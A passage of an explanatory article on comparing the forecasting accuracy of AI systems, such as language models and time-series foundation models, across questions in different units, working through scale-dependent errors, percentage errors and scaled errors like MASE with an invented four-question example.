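# Comparing AI forecasting skill across questions measured in different units

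## Why errors in different units cannot simply be averaged

Comparing two forecasts of a single quantity is easy because the better one is closer to the actual value. It is harder when forecasters answer many questions measured in different units, which is how researchers now test AI systems. One test may include an unemployment rate in per cent, a week's hospital admissions and the price of Bitcoin in dollars. Nobody can say whether an error of 0.1 percentage points is larger than an error of 3,000 admissions until someone decides how to convert them to a common scale, and the choice of conversion can change which system ranks first.

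Publishing a separate ranking for each quantity avoids converting units, and the inflation ranking is the right one for anyone who cares only about inflation. But separate rankings rarely settle which system is better in general. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four language models estimate sixteen US economic indicators in the weeks before each official release. GPT-5 did best on eight, and each of the other three models did best on at least two. Zhao and colleagues wanted one comparable number so that the question of who is better overall "has a well-defined answer". Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, also wanted a single number, because comparisons usually involve many methods and many series, and several measures for each become cumbersome.

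### The parts of a forecast and its error

Here, a question is one quantity to forecast, together with its unit, the date on which the forecaster answers and the date on which the true value, called the outcome, becomes known. The horizon is how far ahead the forecast looks, in time or in steps of the series. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) points out that forecasting one step ahead and forecasting 400 steps ahead can differ completely in how accurate a forecast can be and in which methods do well. Volatility is how much the quantity typically changes over a given stretch of time.

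A forecaster can give a point forecast, which is a single number, or a predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to all possible values. In practice, forecasters often give a distribution as a few quantiles, such as the value that the outcome has a 10 per cent chance of falling below. Statisticians grade distributions with proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Several of these scores are in the outcome's own unit, so they cannot simply be averaged across questions with different units either.

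For a point forecast, Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, define the error as the observed value minus the forecast. The absolute error drops the sign, so that missing by 3 too many and by 3 too few count alike. The squared error multiplies the error by itself, so that a miss twice as large counts four times as much. Over n questions with errors e₁ to eₙ, the two usual averages are

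mean absolute error = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

mean squared error = (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n

For a forecast of admissions, the absolute error is a number of patients, and the squared error is in squared patients, a unit with no practical meaning. People often take the square root of the mean squared error to return to the original unit, which gives the root mean squared error (RMSE). Hewamalage and colleagues class all three measures as scale-dependent.

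The naive forecast is that the last observed value will repeat. It is often a serious benchmark. If a series is a random walk, meaning that each new value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable shock that averages zero, then no method can beat the naive forecast except by luck. Hewamalage and colleagues list stock market data and wind speed as series that come close to being random walks.

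### The two kinds of AI system under test

Time-series foundation models take a time series as input, which is a list of past values of some quantity, usually at regular intervals. Engineers train such a model on a large number of series so that it can forecast a new one without further fitting. Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos are well-known families. *Chronos-2* (2025) compares its model with other pretrained models and with models trained individually on each task. Because the input consists of past values, whoever scores the forecast also has them and can calculate the last value and the volatility.

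Researchers often ask large language models worded questions with no data series attached. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, drew 1,000 such questions from news articles. Their examples include the world's silver supply deficit in 2025, in millions of ounces (117.6), the yearly climate finance that rich countries would commit to by 2035 (300), and the number of deaths confirmed in the crash of Air India flight 171 (260). In the simplest of their three settings, the model gets only the question. Because the question comes without a series, the scorer also has no last value or record of past changes to compare the error with.

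A question can also leave its unit unclear. The 300 in the climate question means billions of dollars, but the unit is missing from the question. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues specified the unit in every prompt, along with details such as whether a growth rate compares with the previous month or the previous year. Language models' forecasts can be far off scale even when the models are given a series of past values. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) reports mean squared errors on standardised data. On one group of series, a time-series model alone had an error below 0.5, while two of four language models that reasoned step by step had errors above 1,000.

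It is unclear whether language models or time-series models forecast better. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested both on simulated data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, giving the language models the series as text. The two best language models improved on the naive forecast by 72.5 and 70 per cent, against 61 to 65 per cent for the best time-series models. In *Beyond Numerical Time Series* (2026), however, time-series models took the top six places. *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) gave sixteen language models relevant news as well as numbers, and most of them did about as well as the time-series models and failed to beat naive baselines on market prices. These rankings would be hard to compare even if the systems were identical, because the tests used different series and did not all turn errors into scores in the same way. *WhatIf-Bench*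 compared errors with those of the naive forecast, while *Beyond Numerical Time Series* divided them by past changes in each series.

### Two systems and four questions

In the invented example below, systems A and B each give a point forecast on four questions. The typical past change is how much the quantity usually moves over a period as long as the forecast horizon.

| Question | Last value | Typical past change | Outcome | A's forecast | B's forecast | A's absolute error | B's absolute error |
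|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate (per cent) | 4.2 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.35 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Weekly hospital admissions | 20,000 | 4,000 | 15,000 | 18,000 | 16,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Bitcoin price (dollars) | 100,000 | 8,000 | 104,000 | 103,000 | 98,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| GDP growth (per cent) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

B is closer on unemployment, admissions and growth, and A is closer only on Bitcoin. Yet A's mean absolute error is about 1,000 and B's is about 1,750, so the plain average puts A well ahead. B's error is 2,000 lower than A's on admissions and 0.45 lower on the two economic rates together, but 5,000 higher on Bitcoin. The economic rates therefore have almost no effect on the averages. Had A forecast an unemployment rate of 14.3 per cent, which would be a depression, its mean error would have risen only from about 1,000 to about 1,003.

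Newspapers often quote Bitcoin in thousands of dollars. In that unit, A's error on the Bitcoin question becomes 1 and B's becomes 6. A's mean falls to about 751 and B's to about 252, so B now ranks first, although neither system has changed a forecast. A health ministry might reasonably report admissions in thousands too. With both changes, the means are about 1.3 for A and 1.9 for B, so A leads again.

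There is nothing special about these numbers. Changing the unit of a question multiplies every system's error on it by the same constant. If A's absolute error on question i is aᵢ and B's is bᵢ, the gap between their averages is

[c₁(a₁ − b₁) + c₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + cₙ(aₙ − bₙ)] / n

where each c is a conversion factor that somebody picked, usually without thinking about it. Make one c large enough and its term decides the sign of the whole sum. So any system that beats its rival on even one question can come first under some choice of units, and a ranking by raw averages is safe only when one system is at least as close on every question. That hardly ever happens with good competitors.

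Squaring the errors makes this worse because it also squares the conversion factor. In the table's units, B's squared errors add up to about 37 million, and 36 million of that comes from Bitcoin.

### The same failure in real comparisons

Using a larger set of questions does not necessarily dilute the problem. Zhao and colleagues checked this on their sixteen indicators, which include inflation, growth, payrolls and house sales. When they added up the squared errors, the payroll count and four counts of housing activity made up more than 99.99 per cent of the total. Existing home sales alone accounted for 45 per cent, although by their estimate share prices react less to surprises in that series than in any of the other fifteen. Consumer price inflation, which accounts for a third of the share-price variance they attribute to these announcements, contributed less than 0.01 per cent. A ranking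 of models by that sum would therefore depend almost entirely on how well they forecast housing and jobs.

Specialists have long made this mistake. In a 1982 survey that Armstrong and Collopy cite, Carbone and Armstrong asked 145 forecasting experts which error measure they preferred for generalising about methods. Practitioners chose the RMSE more often than any other measure, and academics favoured it even more strongly. That same year, Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published the results of the M-competition, which tested many forecasting methods on the same 1,001 series. The economist Arnold Zellner later argued that a Bayesian method had been the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. In 1988, Chatfield re-examined the data and found that five of the series largely determined the RMSE rankings. *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) also attributed good mean squared errors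 in the contest to a small number of series and to the effects of scale.

Armstrong and Collopy then measured how much this distorts a ranking. They split part of the M-competition data into groups of about 18 to 21 series, ranked the same methods by RMSE within each group, and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order every time, and 0 would mean no relation. The average was 0.20, and for forecasts eight quarters ahead it was slightly negative. Differences in units are probably not the whole explanation, because RMSE also gives extra weight to occasional large errors. Still, a researcher who had collected a different twenty series would have got a nearly unrelated ranking.

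Raw averages pose a further problem for language models, which tend to do worse on big numbers. Qin and Andriushchenko asked models for intervals that should contain the outcome 90 per cent of the time. Most models' intervals contained it more than 80 per cent of the time for outcomes between 1 and 10, but less than 65 per cent of the time for outcomes above 100,000. A raw average would give nearly all the weight to the large-scale questions, on which the models are least reliable. Qin and Andriushchenko avoid raw averages because these questions would dominate them.

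### Removing the unit and allowing for difficulty

Researchers use "normalising" for two different tasks, and much confusion comes from doing one and assuming the other is done too. Armstrong and Collopy treat them separately, as scaling and amount of change.

Scaling removes the unit, so that errors in dollars and in patients can be added together. Allowing for the amount of change accounts for some quantities being harder to forecast than others, whatever their unit. In the invented example, unemployment and GDP growth are both in per cent, so their errors could be averaged without any conversion. A's errors are 0.1 points on unemployment and 1.0 on growth, so growth would supply ten elevenths of A's total. But growth usually moves by 1.5 points and unemployment by 0.1, so A missed unemployment by a whole typical change and growth by only two thirds of one. Relative to the typical change,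 A did worse on unemployment, even though it supplies only one eleventh of the total.

In current benchmarks, errors can be hard to compare across datasets even when they have no unit. *It's TIME* (2026) tests twelve time-series foundation models on 98 tasks using unitless error measures, but still lists "varying intrinsic forecastability" between datasets as an obstacle to comparing them. A steady electricity series and a volatile one can have the same scale but differ greatly in how accurately anyone could forecast them.

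Raw errors are often the best measure within a single question, because a hospital manager has to find beds for 3,000 patients, not for some fraction of a typical change. Armstrong and Collopy concede that measures comparing a forecast with a naive one are the least relevant to decisions, because cutting an error from 40 to 20 counts as much as cutting it from 10 to 5. If every error in a test had a known cost in money, those costs would be a common unit and could be added up, but such costs are seldom available for benchmarks that mix Bitcoin with hospital admissions.

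Scoring therefore requires a stand-in for difficulty. It could be the typical past change, which measures how hard the question looked beforehand, or the error of the naive forecast, which measures how far the quantity actually moved. In the example, unemployment moved by 0.2, twice its usual amount, while Bitcoin moved by 4,000 dollars, half its usual amount. So an error on unemployment is twice as large relative to the usual move as relative to the actual one, and an error on Bitcoin is half as large. Scores that rest on these and other choices will disagree about whether A or B is the better forecaster.

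## Matching the error measure to the forecast, and the trouble with percentages

A and B each gave one number per question, but nobody told them what kind of number to give. A forecaster who is unsure about a quantity has a range of possible values in mind and could reasonably summarize that range with several different numbers. The best one to report depends on the scoring rule.

Annual flood damage cannot fall below zero and is occasionally enormous. Suppose a forecaster's beliefs about next year's damage follow a lognormal distribution, so the logarithm of the damage follows a bell curve. The median, which the damage is equally likely to be above or below, is 1 billion dollars, and the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. The mean is then 1.65 billion, because the rare huge floods pull the average up. Both figures are sensible answers to the question "how much damage do you expect?"

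### Absolute error rewards the median, squared error the mean

Raising a forecast by one dollar adds a dollar to the absolute error if the outcome is below the forecast and subtracts a dollar if it is above. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected absolute error as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, so the best forecast is the median. With squared error, distance matters too, so an outcome far above the forecast has more influence than one just below it, and the best forecast is the mean.

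Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls a score consistent for a summary, such as the mean, if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting that summary. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. In the flood example, two systems have the same beliefs about floods, but one reports the mean and the other reports the median. The system that reports the mean has an expected absolute error about 12 per cent higher than the other's, while the system that reports the median has a root mean squared error about 4 per cent higher.

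Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a very volatile asset value to show that a forecaster who reports the true mean can lose when scored by absolute error. A "statistician" knows the process that generates the values and reports the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" reports 0.05 every day. The statistician has the lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist has the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. The best forecast under absolute error is the median, which on any day is less than half of the mean, so the statistician's forecasts are usually too high. Gneiting then added a forecaster who also knows the process but is told in advance which score will be used. Under absolute error, that forecaster reports the median and gets 0.86.

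Gneiting recommends that whoever runs a test either announce the score beforehand or ask for a particular summary and use a score that is consistent for it. *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), a commentary on the M4 forecasting competition, brought this argument to forecasters. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) repeats the advice to choose the summary first and then the score.

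Researchers who test AI systems often don't match the error measure to the forecast. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) explain in *Foundation or Formula?* that the point forecast of Google's TimesFM-3 is its median, so comparing models by squared error puts it at a disadvantage on skewed data. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) also scores predicted medians by squared error. The mismatch can also favour the researchers' own model. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise machine-learning papers that rank models by absolute error when only the researchers' own model was trained to minimise it. With language models the mismatch is easy to fix, because the question can ask for the median.

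Asking for the median is not always wise, though. Retailers often model the daily sales of a slow-selling product with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events. If average sales are below about 0.69 a day, the median is zero. A shop that chose its forecasting system by absolute error could therefore end up with one that always forecasts zero, and would never restock the product. *Error measures*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, gives the same warning about every score that only rescales the absolute error. From here on, we assume that A and B were asked for their medians on all four questions, so absolute error is the right starting point.

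### Three kinds of percentage error

The most familiar way to remove a unit is to divide the error by the outcome. Dollars divided by dollars leave a pure number. If y is the outcome and x the forecast, there are three common versions:

MAPE = the average over questions of |y − x| / |y|

sMAPE = the average over questions of |y − x| / ((|y| + |x|) / 2)

WAPE = the sum of all |y − x| / the sum of all |y|

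MAPE is the mean absolute percentage error. The symmetric MAPE, or sMAPE, which the organisers of the M3 and M4 competitions used, divides the absolute error by the average of forecast and outcome. WAPE, the weighted absolute percentage error, divides the total absolute error by the total of the outcomes. The errors on the four questions under MAPE and sMAPE are as follows, in per cent.

| Question | A's percentage error | B's percentage error | A's symmetric error | B's symmetric error |
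|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 2.3 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Weekly hospital admissions | 20.0 | 6.7 | 18.2 | 6.5 |
| Bitcoin price | 1.0 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| GDP growth | 500.0 | 300.0 | 142.9 | 120.0 |
| Average | 131 | 78 | 41 | 33 |

B does better on both measures, but GDP growth supplies more than 95 per cent of each system's MAPE. Growth was 0.2 per cent, and dividing by such a small number makes even a small miss a large percentage error. If growth had been 0.1 per cent instead, A's MAPE would have been 281 per cent and B's 178. sMAPE reduces this effect, but growth still makes up nearly nine tenths of the total.

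WAPE gives the opposite ranking, with 3.4 per cent for A and 5.9 for B. The sum of outcomes is the same for both systems, so WAPE always ranks them as the raw mean absolute error does. Although WAPE is a percentage, it also depends on the units, as that measure does. With Bitcoin quoted in thousands of dollars, A's WAPE becomes 19.9 per cent and B's 6.7, which puts B ahead again.

Pooling works when all the outcomes share a unit, as with admissions at fifty hospitals. There, WAPE is an average of the percentage errors that gives bigger hospitals more weight, and a single week with no admissions causes no problem. Calculating a WAPE for each series and then averaging them removes the units, but *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, warns that this average and the pooled figure are different statistics. The distinction matters for a benchmark such as *ChronoScribe*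 (2026), which draws on 30 datasets from fields including energy, finance and healthcare and has both sMAPE and WAPE among its five main error measures.

### Why MAPE rewards low forecasts

MAPE is absolute error with each possible outcome y weighted by 1/y, so an outcome of 0.5 counts twice as much as an outcome of 1 and four times as much as an outcome of 2. The best forecast under absolute error is the median of the forecaster's beliefs, so the best forecast under MAPE is the median after this reweighting, which always shifts the beliefs downwards. Gneiting derives this result for positive quantities in general.

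In the flood example, let z be the logarithm of the damage. The bell curve gives z a weight proportional to e^(−z²/2), and dividing by the damage multiplies this by e^(−z). The product is proportional to e^(−(z+1)²/2), which is the same bell curve moved one unit to the left. Its median is at z = −1, so the best report is e^(−1), or 0.37 billion dollars. The forecaster believes there is an 84 per cent chance that the damage will exceed this figure.

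Reporting 0.37 gives an expected MAPE of 68 per cent, compared with 113 per cent for the median and 197 per cent for the mean. A forecast of zero always gives exactly 100 per cent, so a system that forecast no damage every year would score better than one that honestly reported its median.

The effect grows with uncertainty about the quantity. If the quantity's logarithm has a standard deviation of s, the best report under MAPE is the median multiplied by e^(−s²). At s = 0.1, roughly a 10 per cent uncertainty, that is only 1 per cent below the median. MAPE therefore distorts forecasts seriously only for quantities that forecasters know badly.

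Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) favours low forecasts because a forecast of a positive quantity can be at most 100 per cent too low, while there is no limit to how far it can be too high. *How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (2026), which tested ways of predicting how long a language model takes to generate text, contains an extreme case. One of the forecasters was itself a language model, Qwen. When it had no examples to learn from, its forecasts were on average 98.6 per cent too short, and none was within a factor of two of the truth. Its MAPE was also 98.6 per cent, so it would have ranked above a forecaster that guessed exactly double the true time on every job, which would have scored 100 per cent.

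Kolassa and Martin use a die to show that MAPE can reward forecasts that are too low. Always forecasting the average roll, 3.5, gives a MAPE of 71 per cent in the long run, while always forecasting 2 gives 52 per cent. *Error measures* warns that a forecaster with some statistical sense might be tempted to cut every forecast by 10 per cent. Low forecasts can also be favoured unintentionally. Tofallis shows in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* that people who use MAPE to choose among methods systematically choose those that predict too low.

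Dividing by the forecast instead reverses the bias. In Gneiting's simulation, an "optimist" who forecasts 5 every day, several times the usual value, has an error of 0.87 on this measure, compared with 0.97 for the statistician. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* extends the analysis to two large families of such scores, which can reward either pessimism or optimism.

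MAPE also causes trouble in tests that ask about both the parts and the whole, such as regional and national admissions. Means add up, so the best national forecast by squared error is the sum of the best regional ones. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) works through a case with two independent, skewed series, each with a mean of 2. By MAPE, the best forecast for each series is 0.69, but the best forecast for their total is 2.67, nearly twice the sum of the two. A system would therefore score worse on MAPE if its regional forecasts added up to its national forecast.

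### In what sense sMAPE is symmetric

If the outcome is 150 and the forecast 100, MAPE is 33 per cent. If the outcome is 100 and the forecast 150, it is 50 per cent. Spyros Makridakis used these numbers to argue for sMAPE, which divides the error by the average of the forecast and the outcome. *Lost in Serialization* (2025) repeats the arithmetic, dividing the error of 50 by the average of 125 to get 40 per cent in both cases. So sMAPE stays the same when the forecast and outcome are swapped.

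Swapping the forecast and the outcome leaves sMAPE unchanged, but scorers hold the outcome fixed and compare different forecasts of it. Goodwin and Lawton showed in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error* (1999) that sMAPE is not symmetric when used this way. With an outcome of 100, forecasts of 50 and 150 both have an absolute percentage error of 50 per cent, so MAPE treats them equally. Their sMAPEs are 67 and 40 per cent, so sMAPE penalises the forecast that is too high much less. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* still mistakenly describes sMAPE as penalising forecasts that are too high and too low equally.

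That description is right if "equally" refers to ratios. If r is the forecast divided by the outcome, sMAPE is |r − 1| / ((r + 1) / 2), which is the same for r and 1/r. Forecasts of half the outcome and double the outcome therefore both score 67 per cent. For the floods, whose logarithm is symmetric, the best report under sMAPE is the median, 1. For a die, whose rolls are symmetric on the ordinary scale, the best report is 4, with an expected error of 46 per cent, against 47 per cent for the average of 3.5. In general the best report is not a familiar summary such as the mean or the median, so an evaluator cannot ask forecasters for a named summary that suits sMAPE and can only announce the score in advance.

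Tofallis's proposal, the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to outcome, is a more direct way to penalize forecasts of half and double the outcome equally. Forecasters minimize the expected absolute value of this logarithm by reporting the median of their distribution.

Published sMAPE figures for the same forecasts can also differ by a factor of two. R-bloggers' *Errors on percentage errors* traces how Armstrong, Flores and Makridakis each defined a version. Flores's is exactly half of Armstrong's, so forecasts that score 40 per cent in one paper could score 20 in another. Flores and Makridakis also misstated the range of possible values, because they overlooked cases where forecast and outcome have opposite signs.

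### Zeros, negative values and the choice of zero point

When the outcome is zero, MAPE requires division by zero. Some forecasting software silently leaves out such periods. Kolassa objects in a forum answer that this amounts to not caring what anyone forecast for them. Ebrahim and colleagues could not calculate a MAPE on any of their simulated series of occasional sales. sMAPE gives 200 per cent for any positive forecast, whether it was 3 or 3,000. If the forecast is also zero, sMAPE is zero divided by zero, and the scorer has to invent a rule.

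Negative values cause similar trouble. If the denominator of sMAPE omits absolute values, the result can be negative, as Hyndman and Koehler found with Walt Disney share returns in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. With absolute values, every forecast with the wrong sign scores 200 per cent. If an economy shrinks by 0.1 per cent, a forecast of 0.1 per cent growth scores the same as a forecast of 8 per cent growth. Even so, Hewamalage and colleagues keep finding machine-learning papers that use MAPE on series with values between −1 and 1.

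A less visible problem affects quantities that never come near zero. Percentages make sense only when zero means that there is none of the thing, and Armstrong and Collopy list this restriction as a disadvantage of MAPE. Temperature is the standard counterexample. A forecast of 22 degrees Celsius for a day that reaches 20 is 10 per cent off, but in kelvins, which start at absolute zero, the same forecast is 0.7 per cent off.

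In economic data the zero point often depends on how the question is worded. If unemployment is 4.4 per cent, 95.6 per cent of the labour force is employed. A's error of 0.1 percentage points is 2.3 per cent of the unemployment rate but 0.1 per cent of the employed share, although forecasts of the two figures contain the same information.

This choice can also reverse the ranking of A and B. If the GDP question asks for the level instead of growth, with last year's level set to 100, the outcome is 100.2 and the two systems' errors fall from 500 and 300 per cent to 1.0 and 0.6 per cent. If the Bitcoin question asks how much the price will change, the outcome is a rise of 4,000 dollars. A forecast a rise of 3,000 and B a fall of 2,000, so their errors are 25 and 150 per cent. With both changes, A's MAPE is 12 per cent and B's is 40. The forecasts are the same as before, but A now wins by a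 wide margin, because dividing by the outcome makes the ranking depend on where zero is set, though not on the unit.

### Small counts

Even when a quantity has a true zero, a percentage error can reflect the size of the number more than the quality of the forecast. If a count follows a Poisson distribution, a forecaster who knows the exact average still misses by about 0.8 times its square root, and cannot do better without knowing more about the individual events. At an average of 10, the miss is 2.5, or 25 per cent. At 10,000 it is 80, or 0.8 per cent. If a test averaged percentage errors over a small county and a large state with these averages, the county would contribute about thirty times as much to the total as the state, even if the forecaster knew both averages exactly.

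Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, constructed an artificial forecast that was equally good for every product in retail sales data from the M5 competition, then scored it by department. In a food department, where the average product sold 2.45 units a day, the absolute error was 0.90 and the WAPE was 37 per cent. In a hobby department, where the average product sold 0.32 units a day, the absolute error was 0.24 and the WAPE was 77 per cent. A manager would wrongly conclude that the food forecasts needed work if judging by absolute error, or that the hobby forecasts did if judging by WAPE. Tichy and colleagues would call a 70 per cent error excellent for a product that sells one unit a day, and a 20 per cent error disappointing for one that sells a hundred.

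They consider comparisons between systems on the same data much safer, because unavoidable noise affects every system similarly. That is fair, but we still have to decide how much each question should count. An average of percentage errors gives the most weight to the smallest counts, where luck accounts for the largest share of the error.

### Where percentages work

People like percentages because they understand them. A manager who hears that last month's forecasts were 7 per cent off knows roughly what that means, but few managers could interpret a root mean squared error. Gneiting collected surveys of the error measures businesses use. In 1982, 9 per cent of respondents used the absolute percentage error, and in three surveys between 1995 and 2007 the share was between 44 and 52 per cent. *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, weighs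 statistical criteria against the needs of users and prefers sMAPE and the mean squared error for reporting how well a method did.

sMAPE also has a formal justification. Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen, in *How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*, treat the forecast and the measured outcome as two approximations of an unknown true value. They then look for the smallest relative error that would put both within range of one such value. If x is the smaller number and y the larger, the true value v must satisfy y ≤ v(1 + ε) and x ≥ v(1 − ε). Such a v exists only if ε is at least (y − x) / (y + x), which is half of the sMAPE term. The derivation holds for non-negative values, and it treats the outcome as no more reliable than the forecast. That is defensible for a first estimate of GDP, which statisticians will revise, but strange for a Bitcoin price, which the exchange records exactly.

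The choice of measure may also matter less than its critics suggest. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* compared the common measures in a large empirical study and found only small discrepancies between them. However, the study ranked the methods on each series and averaged the ranks, which discards the size of the errors. A single 500 per cent miss therefore cannot swamp the rest, and a measure that fails by producing such misses will look better than it would in a plain average. *Time to Revist Exact Match* (2025) scored language models on questions about time and found that rankings by sMAPE closely matched rankings by the share of exactly correct answers, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.92 in absolute value on two datasets. When the researchers instead divided errors by a typical variation for the task, the correlation fell to about 0.4.

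Percentage errors suit positive quantities that have a true zero, stay well above it, and are fairly well known to forecasters. In the example, hospital admissions and the price of Bitcoin fit this description best, but even for them a percentage doesn't show how hard each was to forecast. A's forecast of admissions was off by 20 per cent and B's forecast of Bitcoin by less than 6 per cent, yet each error was three quarters of the amount by which the quantity usually moves.

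## Dividing by how much the quantity usually moves

In 2006, Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed dividing each forecast error by the typical past change in the same series. They called the average size of these scaled errors the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, and argued in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* that scaled errors should become the standard measure.

They tried the common measures on three real series: an M3 competition series whose consecutive values were sometimes equal, the monthly returns on Walt Disney shares, and the monthly sales of a lubricant, which were sometimes zero. MASE was the only measure they tabulated that worked on all three. The others required dividing by zero or by numbers close to zero on at least one series.

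### How to calculate a scaled error

Start with the values that are available when the forecaster answers, y₁ to yₖ in order of time. Take the change from each value to the next, drop the signs and average:

Q = (|y₂ − y₁| + |y₃ − y₂| + … + |yₖ − yₖ₋₁|) / (k − 1)

Q is the normaliser. It equals the average error the naive forecast would have made over the history, forecasting one step ahead each time. Each question i has its own normaliser Qᵢ and its own error eᵢ, and over n questions

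MASE = (|e₁|/Q₁ + |e₂|/Q₂ + … + |eₙ|/Qₙ) / n

Many series repeat a pattern every year or every day. Toy sales, for example, fall every January, and the size of that fall is a poor measure of how hard the sales are to forecast. For such series, Q is the average of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ|, where the seasonal lag m is 12 for monthly data with a yearly pattern and 24 for hourly data with a daily one. Q is then the average absolute error of the seasonal naive forecast on past data.

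In the running example, the typical past change serves as Q.

| Question | Typical past change | A's scaled error | B's scaled error | Naive forecast's scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Weekly hospital admissions | 4,000 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Bitcoin price | 8,000 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GDP growth | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.48 | 1.24 |

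B wins, and no single question dominates the total. GDP growth accounted for more than 95 per cent of each system's MAPE, but it now accounts for about a quarter of A's total and a fifth of B's.

### Why the unit and the zero point drop out

Changing a quantity's unit and zero point turns every value y into cy + d. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, uses c = 1.8 and d = 32. The error becomes (cy + d) − (cx + d) = c(y − x), so d cancels. It also cancels from every past change, and the size of c cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the scaled error. The employed share of the labour force is 100 minus the unemployment rate, so c is −1 and d is 100. A's scaled error is 1.0 on either figure, whereas its percentage error was more than twenty times as large for the unemployment rate as for the employed share.

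This works only if the conversion applies to the whole history in the same way. Asking for the change in the Bitcoin price rather than the price turns the history into a series of changes, which has a different Q. If the price is a random walk with bell-curved shocks, the typical difference between two successive changes is √2 times the typical size of one change. Q rises from 8,000 to about 11,300 dollars, and B's scaled error on Bitcoin falls from 0.75 to 0.53. The averages become 0.63 for A and 0.42 for B. The rewording still matters a little, but much less than under MAPE, where it helped cause the reversal.

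Q also has the advantage of being fixed before anyone knows the outcome. Dividing by a fixed number does not change which report is best, so the best report under MASE is still the median, as it is under plain absolute error.

Dividing by Q still applies a conversion factor, 1/Q, to each question, like the factors that made the raw averages arbitrary. It is an improvement because the factor now comes from a rule applied to the history. But someone still has to choose which stretch of history to use and how far apart the compared values should be, and these choices can decide the ranking. In the example, A overtakes B if Bitcoin's normaliser drops below about 3,950 dollars, roughly half of its value in the table.

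### Squared errors and standard deviations

The squared counterpart of MASE is the root mean squared scaled error, which the organisers of the M5 competition used. For one series it is

RMSSE = √(mean squared error of the forecasts / mean squared past change)

RMSSE squares the errors, so it suits forecasts of the mean. It can rank forecasts differently from MASE, as a simulation by Ebrahim and colleagues showed. They generated 7,200 artificial series from nine known processes to test TimesFM-3. One process imitated a product that sells in only 30 per cent of periods. For this process, forecasting zero every time gave the lowest MASE at every length of history, between 0.67 and 0.72, against 0.68 to 0.78 for TimesFM-3. On RMSSE, the all-zero forecast scored 0.79 to 0.83, worse than the simple average of past sales, which scored 0.69 to 0.74.

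Machine-learning researchers often divide by a standard deviation instead, usually by standardising each series before they calculate errors. A standard deviation measures how widely the values spread around their average, which can be very different from how much they change from one observation to the next. Over a random walk of k steps, the standard deviation of the values is about √(k/6) times that of a single step. With 600 past values it is about ten times as large, and with 2,400 about twenty times, so the same forecast error gets half the score only because the history is longer.

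For a series that fluctuates independently around a steady average, dividing by the standard deviation is better than dividing by past changes. The standard deviation hardly depends on the length of the history, and a forecaster who always reports the past average scores 1. Dividing by past changes makes that forecaster look better, with a score of about 0.71, because two independent values differ by √2 times as much as one value differs from the average.

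Hewamalage and colleagues describe another variant, from 2018, which divides by the spread of the outcomes in the test period across all series. That spread isn't known when the forecast is made. It is also the same for every system on a dataset, so within the dataset this variant ranks systems exactly as raw squared error does, and the series with the largest values again dominate the ranking.

### What a score below 1 means

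Forecasting papers often treat a MASE below 1 as a win over the naive forecast. *NeuralProphet* (2021), which presents a forecasting tool of that name, counts any value below 1 as an improvement. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) is more careful and says that a scaled error below 1 is better than the average naive forecast on the training data. Q measures the naive forecast's error in that earlier period, not in the new period that the tested forecasts cover.

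In the example, the quantities moved more than usual and the naive forecast scored 1.24, so a system with a MASE of 1.1 would have beaten it. When quantities move less than usual, a system can score below 1 and still lose to the naive forecast. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports this in one group of its benchmark, monthly Wikipedia page views, where an automatic exponential-smoothing method scored 0.94 and the seasonal naive forecast scored 0.82.

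Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared thirteen forecasters: four classical methods, three models trained on each dataset and six pretrained ones. They used seven groups of series, covering Wikipedia page views, weather, air quality, Danish electricity and exchange rates. Every forecast started from 1 January 2026, a date they chose so that no model could have seen the outcomes. They write that all six pretrained models were released before then, but Ebrahim and colleagues date the release of one, TimesFM-3, to 31 August 2026, although its documented training data end in 2023.

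A forecaster can score well below 1 without much skill. On a noisy series, a forecaster who just reports the average can get 0.71. If a series climbs by 100 a month, give or take 10, the normaliser is about 100, so anyone who extends the line scores around 0.1.

### Forecasts several steps ahead

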